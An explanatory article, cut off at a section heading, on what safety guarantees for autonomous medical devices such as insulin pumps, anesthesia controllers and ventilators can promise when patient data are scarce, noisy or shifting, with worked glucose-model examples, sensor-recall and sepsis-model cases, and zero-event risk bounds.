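# Safety guarantees for autonomous medical devices when patient data are scarce, noisy or shifting

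## How a device that treats patients by itself works, and what a safety guarantee says

A closed-loop medical system measures a patient, computes a treatment from the measurement, delivers the treatment and measures again, with little or no human action in between. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s guidance to manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), lists the components: sensors that measure something in the body, a control algorithm, and actuators, such as infusion pumps, that deliver or remove a drug, a gas or energy. Engineers also call such a device a medical cyber-physical system, because software and a physical process (here a human body) act on each other continuously.

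Such a device can react sooner and more steadily than a nurse with many patients or a person who is asleep. It can also deliver the wrong treatment repeatedly before anyone notices. A safety guarantee is meant to rule that out, or at least quantify the risk. This is hard because patients differ and change over time. It is harder still when the algorithm includes a learned component, one whose behavior developers fitted to data, such as a glucose predictor or a dosing policy. The device's safety then depends on how well those data represent the patient wearing it.

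### Three devices

In type 1 diabetes the pancreas stops making insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients have to take it. Too little insulin damages blood vessels, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can cause coma or death within hours. Automated insulin delivery combines a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that estimates blood glucose every few minutes, with an insulin pump and an algorithm. The review *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* describes the systems on the market as hybrids because users still have to announce meals to the system.

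Anesthesia requires faster adjustments. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023) tested a system that controls a sedative, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant together. It uses an index of brain activity, measured by a sensor on the forehead, and the muscle's response to electrical pulses. In 119 surgical patients, sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87 percent of operating time under automatic control, compared with 65 percent when anesthesiologists adjusted the drugs by hand. An anesthesiologist watched the automatic group throughout, and Nagata and colleagues insist that the system cannot replace one.

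The third device is a ventilator running INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode that adjusts the size and rate of breaths, the oxygen fraction and the pressure left in the lungs after each breath. It bases these settings on the patient's own breathing activity, airway pressure, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, according to the trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*. In a trial with 1,201 intensive care patients, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), the automated group spent a median of 16.7 of the first 28 days alive and off the ventilator, compared with 16.3 in the conventional group, a difference that chance can easily explain. Ventilation quality was better under automation. A loop can therefore control its measured variables well without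 visibly improving the outcomes that matter to patients.

### One five-minute cycle

The Omnipod 5, a patch pump made by Insulet, runs its loop every five minutes. Suppose a user needs about 1 unit of background insulin an hour (the basal rate), has set a glucose target of 120 mg/dL and ate a snack half an hour ago.

The cycle starts with a CGM reading, say 165 mg/dL. The sensor sits in tissue, so the reading estimates blood glucose with some error and lag. The algorithm then predicts glucose over the next 60 minutes, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of recent systems. It must also track insulin on board, the part of earlier doses that has yet to act. The position statement *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* explains that this calculation depends mainly on a setting for how long insulin acts, from 2 to 6 hours.

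The algorithm then chooses the dose, using a type of control called model predictive control. It tests possible doses on a model of the patient, picks the plan whose predicted glucose best fits the target, carries out only the first step, and plans again when the next reading arrives five minutes later. If it predicts 190 mg/dL for our user, it gives more than the basal rate. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, another review, puts the limit at four times the adaptive basal rate, which for this user means a third of a unit per cycle instead of the usual twelfth. The pump delivers the insulin under the skin as a very small dose. If the prediction is low, the system reduces or pauses the flow.

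A slower outer loop recalculates the basal rate from the user's recent daily insulin at each patch change, about every 72 hours. This is a modest way of learning about a patient from data. At least one commercial algorithm, Diabeloop's DBLG1, uses machine learning more directly.

### The Bergman minimal model

Feedback corrects a bad dose only after the error shows in the patient's glucose, and insulin acts slowly. The standard model of this delay dates from the summer of 1978, when the physiologist Richard Bergman and the engineer Claudio Cobelli looked for the simplest equations that could reproduce how glucose returns to normal after a glucose injection. *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation* (Bergman, 2021) recounts that they started with a very simple model and added complexity step by step, but no version fitted the blood samples until they included a delay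 in insulin's effect. Later experiments traced the delay to the slow passage of insulin from the blood into the fluid around the cells.

Bergman's original takes the insulin level in the blood as given. For an insulin pump one needs a further equation for that level, and a term for food. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, use this form, where a dot means the rate of change per minute:

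$$\dot{G} = -S_G\,G - X\,(G+G_b) + D$$

$$\dot{X} = -P_2\,X + P_3\,I$$

$$\dot{I} = -n\,(I+I_b) + u/V$$

$G$ is blood glucose minus the patient's resting level $G_b$, so a meter would show $G+G_b$. The term $-S_G G$ is the body's tendency to return glucose to its resting level without any change in insulin; Bergman named this tendency glucose effectiveness. $X$ is remote insulin action, the effect of the insulin that has reached the tissues. It multiplies the glucose present, so the same insulin removes more glucose when glucose is high. $D$ is glucose arriving from food.

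In the second equation, $X$ builds up at a rate proportional to $I$, the amount by which insulin in the blood plasma exceeds its resting level $I_b$, and fades on its own. In the third, the body clears plasma insulin at the rate $n$, while the pump adds $u$ milliunits (mU) a minute, which are diluted in a volume $V$.

Singh and colleagues give population averages for all the parameters except the two resting levels, which are specific to each patient. The right-hand column shows what each value implies.

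| Parameter | Average value | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| $S_G$, glucose effectiveness | 0.028 per minute | without food or extra insulin, a deviation from rest halves in about 25 minutes |
| $P_2$, fading of insulin action | 0.025 per minute | insulin action halves in about 28 minutes once plasma insulin is back at rest |
| $P_3$, build-up of insulin action | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per minute² per mU/L | more insulin in the blood gives proportionally more action |
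| $n$, insulin clearance | 5/54 per minute | with the pump off, plasma insulin halves in about 7.5 minutes |
| $V$, distribution volume | 12 liters | 1 unit (1,000 mU) raises plasma insulin by about 83 mU/L |

The ratio $P_3/P_2$ is the patient's insulin sensitivity. Here it is 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, close to the mean of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ that the review *Lipid Composition of Cell Membranes and Its Relevance in Type 2 Diabetes* reports for healthy volunteers. The review gives 0.021 for glucose effectiveness, a quarter lower than the value in the table, so even the averages are not settled. Individual patients differ much more. Singh and colleagues tested several controllers, all set to the average values, on a simulated patient with three times the average sensitivity. One of them, a sliding mode controller (an established design for uncertain systems), had kept the average patient out of hypoglycemia entirely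 but left the sensitive patient below 70 mg/dL for 35 percent of the time.

The fact that $u$ can never be negative matters more for safety than any single value in the equations. The pump can add insulin or stop adding it, but it cannot remove any. With the average values, a dose that enters the blood immediately reaches its greatest action after about 19 minutes, and nearly half of that action remains an hour after the dose. Real pumps infuse insulin under the skin, and it takes time to reach the blood, so the true delay is longer. After an overdose, the device can stop the basal flow and wait. The quick remedies are sugar and, in severe cases, an emergency dose of glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. Somebody has to be awake to take or give either one. According to Guideline Central's summary (2025), the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards now promote oral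 glucose in first-aid kits for this purpose.

This means that the next cycle can correct a dose that was too small, but a dose that was too large has to wear off. Designers of insulin systems therefore guard first against glucose falling too low. In anesthesia, the priority can instead be to avoid giving too little. Nagata and colleagues set a minimum sedative concentration so that nobody would wake during surgery, and one patient spent long stretches more deeply sedated than intended because the system was not allowed to go below that minimum.

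### The four parts of a guarantee

Most safety statements about insulin systems use glucose limits that clinicians have agreed on. The target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and time in range is the share of readings inside it. A reading below 70 mg/dL is hypoglycemia, and one below 54 mg/dL is clinically serious. The international goal is at least 70 percent of readings in range, with strict limits on time below 70 mg/dL.

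A guarantee built on these limits needs four parts:

- a property, which must be definite enough to be true or false: "glucose stays above 54 mg/dL overnight", for example, and not "the system is safe"
- the patients and conditions to which the property applies, such as adults with type 1 diabetes, at home, who announce their meals
- a certainty, which may be "always" or may be a probability
- the assumptions that have to be true for the rest to follow.

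Readers tend to look at a guarantee's property and certainty and overlook its other two parts, where most of the problems lie. The FDA asks manufacturers to specify the intended population, its other illnesses and the place of use, and to determine how much patients vary under both normal and worst-case clinical conditions. The patient population can also change after a device goes on sale. The American College of Physicians' *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025) reports that the American Diabetes Association has dropped its recommended prerequisites for starting automated insulin delivery. If this brings in people unlike the earlier users, a guarantee for the earlier users does not automatically extend to them.

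Statements about safety come in three kinds, which differ mainly in the certainty they offer and in what they assume.

A worst-case guarantee covers every case within stated limits. For insulin, it might state that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times, for every patient whose parameters lie within given ranges and every meal that brings in glucose no faster than a given rate. Singh and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for their controller. The theorem also assumes that the patient starts in range, that errors in estimating the patient's state stay within known bounds, that the design meets a list of numerical conditions, and that the body obeys the three equations above. In 300 simulated three-day runs on those equations, glucose never left the range. They then tested the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables. Six virtual patients eating three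 meals a day spent an average of 93.4 percent of the time in range, with the rest above 180 and none below 70. That is a good result by clinical standards, and it does not contradict the theorem, because the simulated bodies no longer met its assumptions.

A probabilistic guarantee allows failures but limits how often they happen. For an insulin device, it might state that a new patient drawn from the same population as the patients studied has at least a 95 percent probability of keeping glucose above 54 mg/dL through the first night. Such a guarantee usually assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and a new case is statistically like the old ones. If the 95 percent is an average over all patients, the guarantee can hold even when all the failures fall on one recognizable group, such as people with unusually high insulin sensitivity.

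An empirical record describes past results. *Closed-loop therapy* reports that, over twelve months, 47,740 adults on the Omnipod 5 had 66 percent of their time in range and 0.9 percent (about 13 minutes a day) below 70 mg/dL. The great strength of such a record is that it needs no model of the body, but it does not guarantee anything about the next patient, and a figure for the whole group can hide individuals who did badly. It is also a poor basis for choosing between devices. *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* (Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues, 2026) notes that no randomized trial has compared the commercial hybrid systems directly. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, can draw on all three kinds.

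### Neither clean data nor a faithful simulator

To get from a record to a guarantee, a designer needs either enough good data to cover the patients or a model of the body accurate enough to stand in for them. James Weimer is a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University and a founder of two medical device companies, one of which makes a wristband that detects strokes. In *Career*, the abstract of a five-year award from the US National Science Foundation, he argues that existing design methods for learning-enabled systems assume abundant clean data or high-fidelity simulators, and that medicine usually has neither. Developers must then run experiments to produce the data, but ethics and cost keep the experiments few, and running them on a new patient without harm is a separate problem.

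Weimer calls the remaining data "thin". His research page at the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked earlier, lists four causes: variability that the models leave out, shifts between datasets, anomalies, and limits on what sensors can measure. In the talk *MCPS*, Weimer's Pennsylvania colleague Insup Lee (2019) uses the term "Big Thin data" for a large quantity of data that samples the range of patients and situations poorly. Insulin delivery produces data like this. A CGM that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so the 47,740 adults in the Omnipod record could produce nearly 14 million a day. Hardly any would come from the dangerous region below 54 mg/dL, and none would show what a different dose would have done at that moment.

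Weimer offers this as the premise of a research proposal, not as a finding, and it holds better in some fields than in others. Diabetes researchers have a simulator that they accept as a standard for testing insulin systems, but the gap between 100 and 93.4 percent in range shows how much a result can depend on which model stands in for the patient. The premise fits anesthesia better. No pain monitor is in wide clinical use, so Nagata and colleagues had to infer the painkiller dose from its interaction with the sedative, and the surgeon's movements and the electric scalpel disturbed their readings of muscle relaxation. The FDA's closed-loop guidance doesn't provide a ready procedure either, because the agency makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss the design and testing of such algorithms with it directly.

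## How scarce, noisy and shifting data corrupt what the device knows about a patient

Poor data harm a patient through the estimates a device computes from them. An insulin algorithm bases each dose on estimates of the patient's true glucose level, how much food is still being absorbed and how strongly insulin is acting. When data are scarce, several quite different estimates can fit them equally well. Sensor faults bias an estimate in one direction, and records of past treatment can even reverse its sign. A good estimate also goes out of date when the patient changes.

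### Two patients behind one glucose reading

Consider two users of the same insulin device. Both have a resting glucose of 110 mg/dL and the average glucose effectiveness of 0.028 per minute, and both sensors show 150. In patient A, a meal adds glucose at 3 mg/dL per minute, and remote insulin action is 0.01 per minute. Patient B ate more, so the meal adds 4.5 mg/dL per minute, but insulin action is twice as strong, at 0.02. The glucose equation of the minimal model gives their rates of change:

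$$\text{A:}\quad -0.028\times 40-0.01\times 150+3=0.38$$

$$\text{B:}\quad -0.028\times 40-0.02\times 150+4.5=0.38$$

Glucose rises by 0.38 mg/dL per minute in both patients, or about 2 mg/dL between one CGM reading and the next. Even a perfect glucose sensor could not distinguish A from B at this moment. Any meal input $D$ and insulin action $X$ that satisfy $D=1.5+150X$ produce the same rise, so A and B are only two of many possible explanations for it.

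The difference appears when the meal ends and $D$ drops to zero. Glucose then falls by about 2.6 mg/dL per minute in A and 4.1 in B. If insulin action stays constant, glucose in the equation's exact solution approaches $0.028\times 110/(0.028+X)$, which is 81 mg/dL for A and 64 for B.

| Minutes after the meal ends | Glucose in A (mg/dL) | Glucose in B (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 15 | 120 | 106 |
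| 30 | 103 | 85 |
| 45 | 94 | 74 |
| 60 | 88 | 69 |
| 120 | 82 | 64 |

B becomes hypoglycemic after 56 minutes, while A never does. An algorithm using A's numbers predicts that glucose will fall no lower than 81, so it would not stop the insulin and might add more to bring glucose down from 150 to the target. If the patient is actually B, the pump should already have paused insulin delivery.

Constant insulin action is itself an assumption. Holding it at 0.02 requires about 2.6 units of insulin an hour to reach B's blood on top of the resting supply. A meal dose still being absorbed from under the skin can provide that for a while. If plasma insulin fell back to its resting level as soon as the meal ended, insulin action would halve every 28 minutes and B's glucose would get no lower than about 92. The algorithm therefore also needs the amount of insulin that has yet to reach the blood, which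 it can only estimate with a calculation based on a setting.

Data from a different situation would separate A from B. On a night without food, $D$ is zero, so $X$ can be estimated fairly directly from the course of glucose. But a new user has few such nights on record, and insulin may act differently at 3 a.m. than after dinner. Until more data arrive, a designer can fill the gap with population averages. These work worst for people furthest from average, such as the highly sensitive simulated patient whom Singh and colleagues tested.

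### Many readings from few people

A large dataset can contain few patients whose records are complete enough to use. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Emerson, McConville and Guy, 2023) draws on the OpenAPS Data Commons, to which 184 people in 23 countries donated data. Most of them used home-built insulin systems. Only 18 had records complete enough for training a glucose predictor. Those 18 supplied about 1.6 million five-minute samples, covering 19 years of life with diabetes. All 18 were white, and two (11 percent) were female.

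Data are even scarcer for the situations that make glucose hard to control. Emerson and colleagues extracted about 6,600 labels for exercise, fatty or protein-rich meals, caffeine and alcohol from the users' own notes, but roughly 80 percent of the labels came from one participant. For alcohol, which can lower glucose for hours, they compared predictors on 20 samples.

Cutting recordings into many samples can make such a dataset look bigger than it is. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) aimed to detect meals that users had not announced to their insulin system. It used data from a study that 12 patients had completed, but only five of them had enough usable snacks, 55 in all. Turning short stretches of glucose and insulin data into pictures produced 1,555 snack images, about 28 per snack. Images of one snack share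 the same food, insulin and afternoon, and all the images come from five patients, so the sample size for judging how the detector would do on a new patient is five.

In hospital monitoring, labels, meaning experts' judgments of what recordings show, are often scarce. In *Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) drew on a 551-hour effort to label alarms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They proposed using automatic labels for early testing, but observed that these tend to be wrong on difficult cases, such as a patient with unusual physiology or a sensor that has come loose.

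Dangerous events are scarce even in large trials. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, trained glucose forecasters on data from four clinical trials of automated insulin delivery and measured how often they warned of hypoglycemia at least 15 minutes ahead, with alarm thresholds set for about two false alarms a day. On average, the forecasters caught 67.6 percent of ordinary lows but only 49.5 percent of lows that began within half an hour of a bolus (a single larger dose, usually for a meal or to correct high glucose). In one trial, the test patients had just 32 such lows, spread over 11 people, so the estimate that one neural network caught 69 percent of them had a 95 percent interval from 47 to 90 percent.

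The shortage of examples cannot fully explain the missed warnings. Namazi and Shakeri also fitted a linear formula with three inputs, which needs far fewer examples than a neural network, and it too missed more of the lows after a bolus. These lows may be harder to predict. But the shortage does make it uncertain how much worse the warnings are after a bolus, when the patient has just received insulin that nobody can take back.

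### Late, missing and false readings

A CGM reading can lag a fingerstick by as much as 15 minutes, according to WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). Fifteen minutes after the meal ends, patient B's glucose is 106 mg/dL, but a sensor with the full 15-minute lag still shows 150. A real sensor also smooths the signal, so the error would look less abrupt. The lag makes readings too high when glucose is falling, so the algorithm keeps delivering insulin after it should have stopped, and too low when glucose is rising, so the insulin comes late.

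Pressure on the sensor causes a different error. A user who rolls onto the sensor while asleep squeezes the tissue around it, and the reading can drop steeply even though blood glucose has hardly changed. Clinicians call this a compression low. The algorithm pauses insulin in response to the false low, and real glucose climbs until the user turns over or the reading recovers.

Sensors also lose contact or stop transmitting. When this happens in use, the algorithm has only an old reading and its own forecast. In training data, researchers usually fill the gap. Emerson and colleagues followed common practice by interpolating between the readings on either side and discarding stretches with gaps of more than 30 minutes. But a smooth line from 76 to 80 mg/dL would miss a short dip to 66 in between. Interpolation also uses the reading after the gap, which a device in use would not yet have.

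Random errors of this kind partly average out over many readings, but a manufacturing fault biases a sensor in the same direction for as long as the patient wears it. On November 24, 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States, some of which gave false low readings. The company traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about half the sensors had already been used or had expired. It had by then received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none in the US. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and the same seven deaths as of January 7, 2026, and in February the agency put the recall in its most serious class. Abbott describes the events as potentially associated with the fault, so the counts may include harm that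 the fault did not cause.

The FDA warned that a false low glucose reading might lead users to eat too many carbohydrates, or to skip or delay insulin. A closed loop would make the insulin mistake by itself, because it responds to a low reading by withholding insulin. Abbott's own monitoring found the problem because users reported wrong readings, according to its *Urgent Medical Device Correction*. This safeguard weakens when users check their readings less often, which automation is partly meant to allow.

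False high readings are the more immediate danger for an insulin pump, because the algorithm responds by delivering extra insulin. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* covers certain Libre 3 sensors, from the same product family, that could read too high.

### Meals that the record gets wrong

Users' meal entries are unreliable because carbohydrates are hard to count. Emerson and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients overestimated carbohydrates by 40 percent on average. Users also fail to report some meals. When they treat low blood sugar with 15 to 20 grams of fast sugar, they often don't enter it because they don't want insulin for it.

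The two patients above show how misreported meals distort an estimate of insulin action. Patient A's glucose rises by 0.38 mg/dL per minute with a true meal input of 3, which implies an insulin action of $(3-1.5)/150=0.01$. If A overstates the meal by 40 percent, the input becomes 4.2 and the implied action 0.018, which is 80 percent too high. The algorithm will then give too little insulin. If A understates the meal by 40 percent, the implied action drops to 0.002. Insulin then appears to work at a fifth of its true strength, and the algorithm would naturally respond with a large overdose.

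If A forgets to report the meal, the input is zero and the implied action is −0.01. The equation can then fit the rising glucose only if insulin raises it. The formula Ngabonziza and colleagues use for insulin sensitivity depends on the meal in the same way. The glucose absorbed from food is in the numerator, so every error in the meal input affects the result.

Researchers can try to repair the record afterwards. Emerson and colleagues compared each glucose trace with a mathematical model of the body and, where the two diverged strongly, added a meal of the size and time that fitted best. This raised the average number of recorded meals and larger snacks from 5.3 to 6.7 a day. The method assumes that the model is right and food explains the difference. Stress, illness or a blocked pump tube can also raise glucose above the model's prediction, and the method would record these rises as meals.

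### How a predictor can learn that insulin raises glucose

The estimated effect of insulin on glucose can have the wrong sign even when every glucose reading and meal record is correct. Suppose a user takes 6 units of insulin with each dinner, and an hour later glucose is 40 mg/dL higher than before. On evenings without dinner, the user takes no insulin and glucose stays flat. Across these evenings, each unit of insulin is associated with a rise of almost 7 mg/dL. The food caused the rise, which would have been larger without insulin, but the record includes no dinner without insulin for comparison.

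Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, so the two move together for a reason other than the treatment's effect. Recording the food does not always solve the problem. If a user always takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, the data can show the combined effect of food and insulin but not the effect of each. Automated systems add a second source of confounding because they give more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Physicians call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment also predicts what will happen next.

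Namazi and Shakeri measured the effect in a simulator, where they could replay the same patient and the same meals with a different insulin plan. The simulated patients used a version of Control-IQ, a commercial insulin algorithm. In their ordinary records, more background insulin went with higher glucose afterwards (correlation 0.45), and each extra unit went with a rise of 65.5 mg/dL. When the researchers changed only the insulin, the correlation was −0.93, and each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. Several forecasting models trained on the ordinary records predicted the wrong direction of glucose change in more than 90 percent of cases when background insulin changed.

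Real records have produced the same mistake. In the data from the 18 home-built systems, larger insulin doses and carbohydrate intake tended to occur together, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Emerson and colleagues trained a neural network on these data and calculated each input's contribution to its predictions. Over four hours, insulin slightly raised predicted glucose on net, and carbohydrates lowered it at some points in the first two hours. The sizes of these contributions may be inaccurate, because the calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, and insulin and carbohydrates are not. The network did get part of the timing right, with insulin lowering predicted glucose most strongly after 45 to 55 minutes.

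This network was also the most accurate of the three predictors compared. The other two had the correct signs built in, and their median errors were 1.9 and 3.5 mg/dL higher for a forecast five minutes ahead. The network's lead was largest during hypoglycemia. Emerson and colleagues suspect that unrecorded sugar is the reason. The sugar raises glucose after a low, but the record shows no cause, so a flexible network can learn the rise as if the body produced it unaided. A predictor that obeys physiology cannot learn this pattern, so it scores worse. If they are right, selecting the predictor with the lowest error favors the one that has best learned the faults in the record. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the mathematical model, however, because the researchers set its parameters from body weight alone instead of fitting them to each patient.

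A dosing algorithm that tests possible doses on a predictor with the sign of insulin's effect reversed would add insulin when glucose is low, to raise it, and withhold insulin when glucose is high. Namazi and Shakeri let each forecaster choose among nine levels of background insulin and compared its choice with the best one in the simulator. The most successful forecaster picked the best level in 11 percent of episodes, which is what random choice would achieve. They caution that their scoring may have favored large doses because it stopped after four hours and missed the lows that came later. But the choices remained poor when they removed the largest doses from the options.

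The problem extends beyond diabetes. *FlatASCEND* (2026) describes a model trained to continue a patient's clinical record, and tests whether drugs in the model have the effects that pharmacology predicts. The model linked insulin to higher glucose. It also linked steroids in sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) to higher mortality, probably because physicians give steroids to sicker patients. More records of the same kind do not fix this, because they repeat the same association. To learn what insulin does, a designer needs doses that vary for reasons unrelated to the patient's state, or knowledge from outside the record, such as the equations of the minimal model.

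### Gaps that carry information

People usually take medical measurements for a reason, so the recorded values are a biased sample of the patient's condition. Someone who feels shaky pricks a finger, so a fingerstick log overstates how often that person's glucose is low. A nurse takes blood when a patient looks ill, so a patient who looks well has no result on file. If measurements went missing at random, the gaps would do limited harm, because the remaining values would still be a fair sample.

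A learned component can use a clinician's decision to order a test as if it were a fact about the patient's body. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this risk in the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Researchers checked its scores for 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals. The model looked accurate if they counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then clinicians already suspected sepsis and no longer needed the prediction, and the model's inputs included their orders and the test results. A device that acted on the score without a clinician would lose the signal that made the score accurate, because nobody would be ordering the tests.

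Insulin data contain a plainer version of the same error. Emerson and colleagues entered zero for every five-minute interval without a carbohydrate entry, to show that the user had not eaten. Some such rule is unavoidable because the predictor needs a number. But the intervals in which people forget to make an entry include the minutes when a person with low glucose is looking for sugar, so they are not typical.

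### Changes in patients, devices and practice

The problems described so far can occur even when the data come from the patients who will use the device. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or conditions represented in the design data and those the device encounters in use. It can make an estimate wrong even if the estimate was correct when the designer made it.

Differences between patients are the most familiar form of shift. Namazi and Shakeri trained the same types of glucose forecaster separately on data from three clinical trials, all of which used the same insulin algorithm. One neural network's typical error an hour ahead was 22 mg/dL in a trial with users aged 14 to 71, but 31 in children aged 6 to 13 and 30 in children under 6. With the same alarm settings, it caught 89 percent of lows in the oldest group and only 50 percent in the youngest. Each version had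 learned from its own age group, so the results could be worse for a child whose device learned from adults. A safety margin based on the oldest group's errors would be about a quarter too narrow for the children.

Insulin sensitivity also changes within one person. Many people need more insulin in the early morning, when hormones that oppose it rise. Fever and infection lower sensitivity, while exercise raises it, sometimes into the following night. Sensitivity falls by roughly 30 percent during puberty, according to clamp studies, in which physiologists infuse insulin and measure how much sugar it takes to hold glucose steady. An adolescent therefore needs over 40 percent more insulin for the same effect, and the need drops again after puberty.

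The main danger is that the patient becomes more sensitive to insulin. Patient A's glucose settles at 81 mg/dL with an insulin action of 0.01 and, by the same formula, at 70 with an action of 0.016. So if exercise makes A 60 percent more sensitive while the insulin in the blood stays the same, a dose that was safe yesterday brings A to the threshold of hypoglycemia today. An algorithm that averages over the past several days will detect the change too late, and after a week of illness it will have adapted to insulin resistance that is about to disappear.

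The data can also shift because the device changes, even when the patient does not. The faulty Libre sensors had the same name as sound ones and could be distinguished only by serial number. Among the home-built insulin systems, Emerson and colleagues found that only AndroidAPS recorded every dose, including the user's preset background rate, which made up about half of all insulin actions. A predictor trained on AndroidAPS records would therefore be missing about half the insulin actions if it were given records from another program, although the patient's treatment had not changed. The meaning of "bolus" also varies between devices. One of the four trials tested a pump that gives frequent small automatic boluses, so a low after a bolus in that trial is a different event from a low after a large dinner dose.

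Finally, patients and staff behave differently from one place or group to another. Lee reports that his colleagues sorted 55 insulin pump users by how they treated the pump's suggested doses. One group followed the suggestion 92 percent of the time, while another took more than the suggested dose 73 percent of the time. A model fitted to the first group would misjudge how much insulin the others have in their bodies, and vice versa. Hospitals similarly differ in whom they test, how early they start treatment and which definition of a disease they use.

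### The Epic Sepsis Model at new hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how such differences can degrade a widely used product. It alerts clinicians and does not treat anyone, but its failure is unusually well documented because hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning it had a 63 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen case of sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without sepsis. A coin toss would reach 0.5. Epic's fact sheet had given an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

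Distribution shift doesn't explain all of that gap. Wong and colleagues left out scores that came after a clinician had already intervened, which removes the advantage the model gets from clinicians' own suspicions, and two studies that define sepsis differently will get different results even on the same patients. But the hospital clearly matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external tests. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that have most use for it.

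Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Unlike the first, which had fixed coefficients for every hospital, it learns from each hospital's own records and uses a newer consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The second version performs better. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The same study found large differences between institutions and many alerts, of which a low share were correct. It advises each hospital to run its own validation before relying on the model.

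Local training works for a hospital because the hospital has data from thousands of past patients. An insulin pump has to adapt to one new user, and it has no data from that person on the first day.

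## How much safety a small number of patients can prove

Developers usually test a new insulin device on only a few people before others use it. Suppose 15 patients use a new dosing algorithm for two weeks, and none has a severe low, meaning an episode of low blood sugar that requires another person's help. The observed harm rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above zero, and the developer can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

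### When nothing goes wrong

Let $p$ be the probability that the algorithm harms a patient within the two weeks. Each patient escapes harm with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent patients all escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 30 percent, all 15 would escape only 0.5 percent of the time, so a trial without harm is strong evidence against so high a rate. If $p$ were 10 percent, they would all escape 21 percent of the time, and the same result is weak evidence. By convention, statisticians rule out the rates that would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$:

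$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 15 patients this is 18 percent. The trial is compatible with an algorithm that harms almost one patient in five.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the formula becomes $p_{\max}\approx 2.996/n$. Rounding up gives the rule of three: if none of $n$ patients is harmed, the harm rate is below $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence.

| Patients, none harmed | Upper bound on the harm rate | Rule of three |
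|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

To show that fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 comes to harm, a developer needs about 2,995 patients, all unharmed (last row). If one of them is harmed, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons who claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of endoscopic operations that the risk may not be zero. It refers them to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

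The 95 percent confidence level means that a developer who always uses this formula will state too low a bound at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that this particular algorithm has a 95 percent probability of meeting the bound. The bound also covers only the period observed in the trial. A harm rate of 1 in 1,000 per night gives a 31 percent chance of at least one event over 365 independent nights.

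Adding the bounds on separate risks gives a total that is too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a developer lists ten ways in which a pump could harm someone, and 100 patients experience none of them. The bound on each risk is 3 percent, and the ten bounds add up to 30 percent. But the bound on all ten risks together is also 3 percent, because all 100 patients went unharmed.

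### Many days from few patients

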